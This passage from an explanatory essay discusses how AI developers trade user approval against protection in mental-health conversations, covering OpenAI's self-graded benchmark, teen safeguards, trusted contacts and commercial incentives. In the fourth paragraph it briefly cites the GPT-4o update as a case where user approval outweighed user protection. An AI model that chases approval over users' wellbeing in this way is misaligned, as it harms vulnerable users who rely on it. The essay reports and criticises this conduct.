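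OpenAI also consulted 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support or mental health. They commented only on less acute conversations, and the researchers concluded that users' views can complement clinical guidance but not replace it. That conclusion is reasonable in an emergency, but less so for everyday stress, where users may know better than a clinician what kind of help they want. Diario TI notes that OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, so the benchmark is not an independent clinical validation.

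Different users may also need different rates. Age is a simple basis for stricter protection because a developer can set one rule for a whole group, though it is a weak indicator of an individual's state of mind. OpenAI has offered parental controls since September 2025. A version made for teenagers can still fail to protect them. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas.

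Signs of distress are a better guide to who needs protection now, but the assistant has to infer something private to read them, and it may mistakenly treat a competent adult as fragile. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that avoids part of this problem by letting adults designate a trusted contact. Users decide in advance, while they are well, what protection they would want in a crisis. This respects their choice but doesn't help people who never expected to need protection.

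In practice, the developer sets the rate and has a financial interest in the result, because users who like an assistant and rely on it come back more often. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. One internal document doesn't show how the company chose its reward weights, and OpenAI has since trained its models to encourage contact with other people. But the GPT-4o update shows how user approval can outweigh user protection without anyone intending harm, because developers can see within days that users like a model, but evidence that it has hurt them takes much longer to appear.

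Developers could let users control tone and how much unsolicited advice they get, while clinicians and regulators set limits for severe harms. Outsiders would still need to see how developers handle the trade-offs that neither covers. Publishing the weight given to each reward would be of little help, since a weight depends on the units of each score. It would be more useful to publish several replies to the same difficult request, ranked in the order that training is meant to favour, and say who chose the order. Clinicians and users could then object to a ranking before the developer trained on it.
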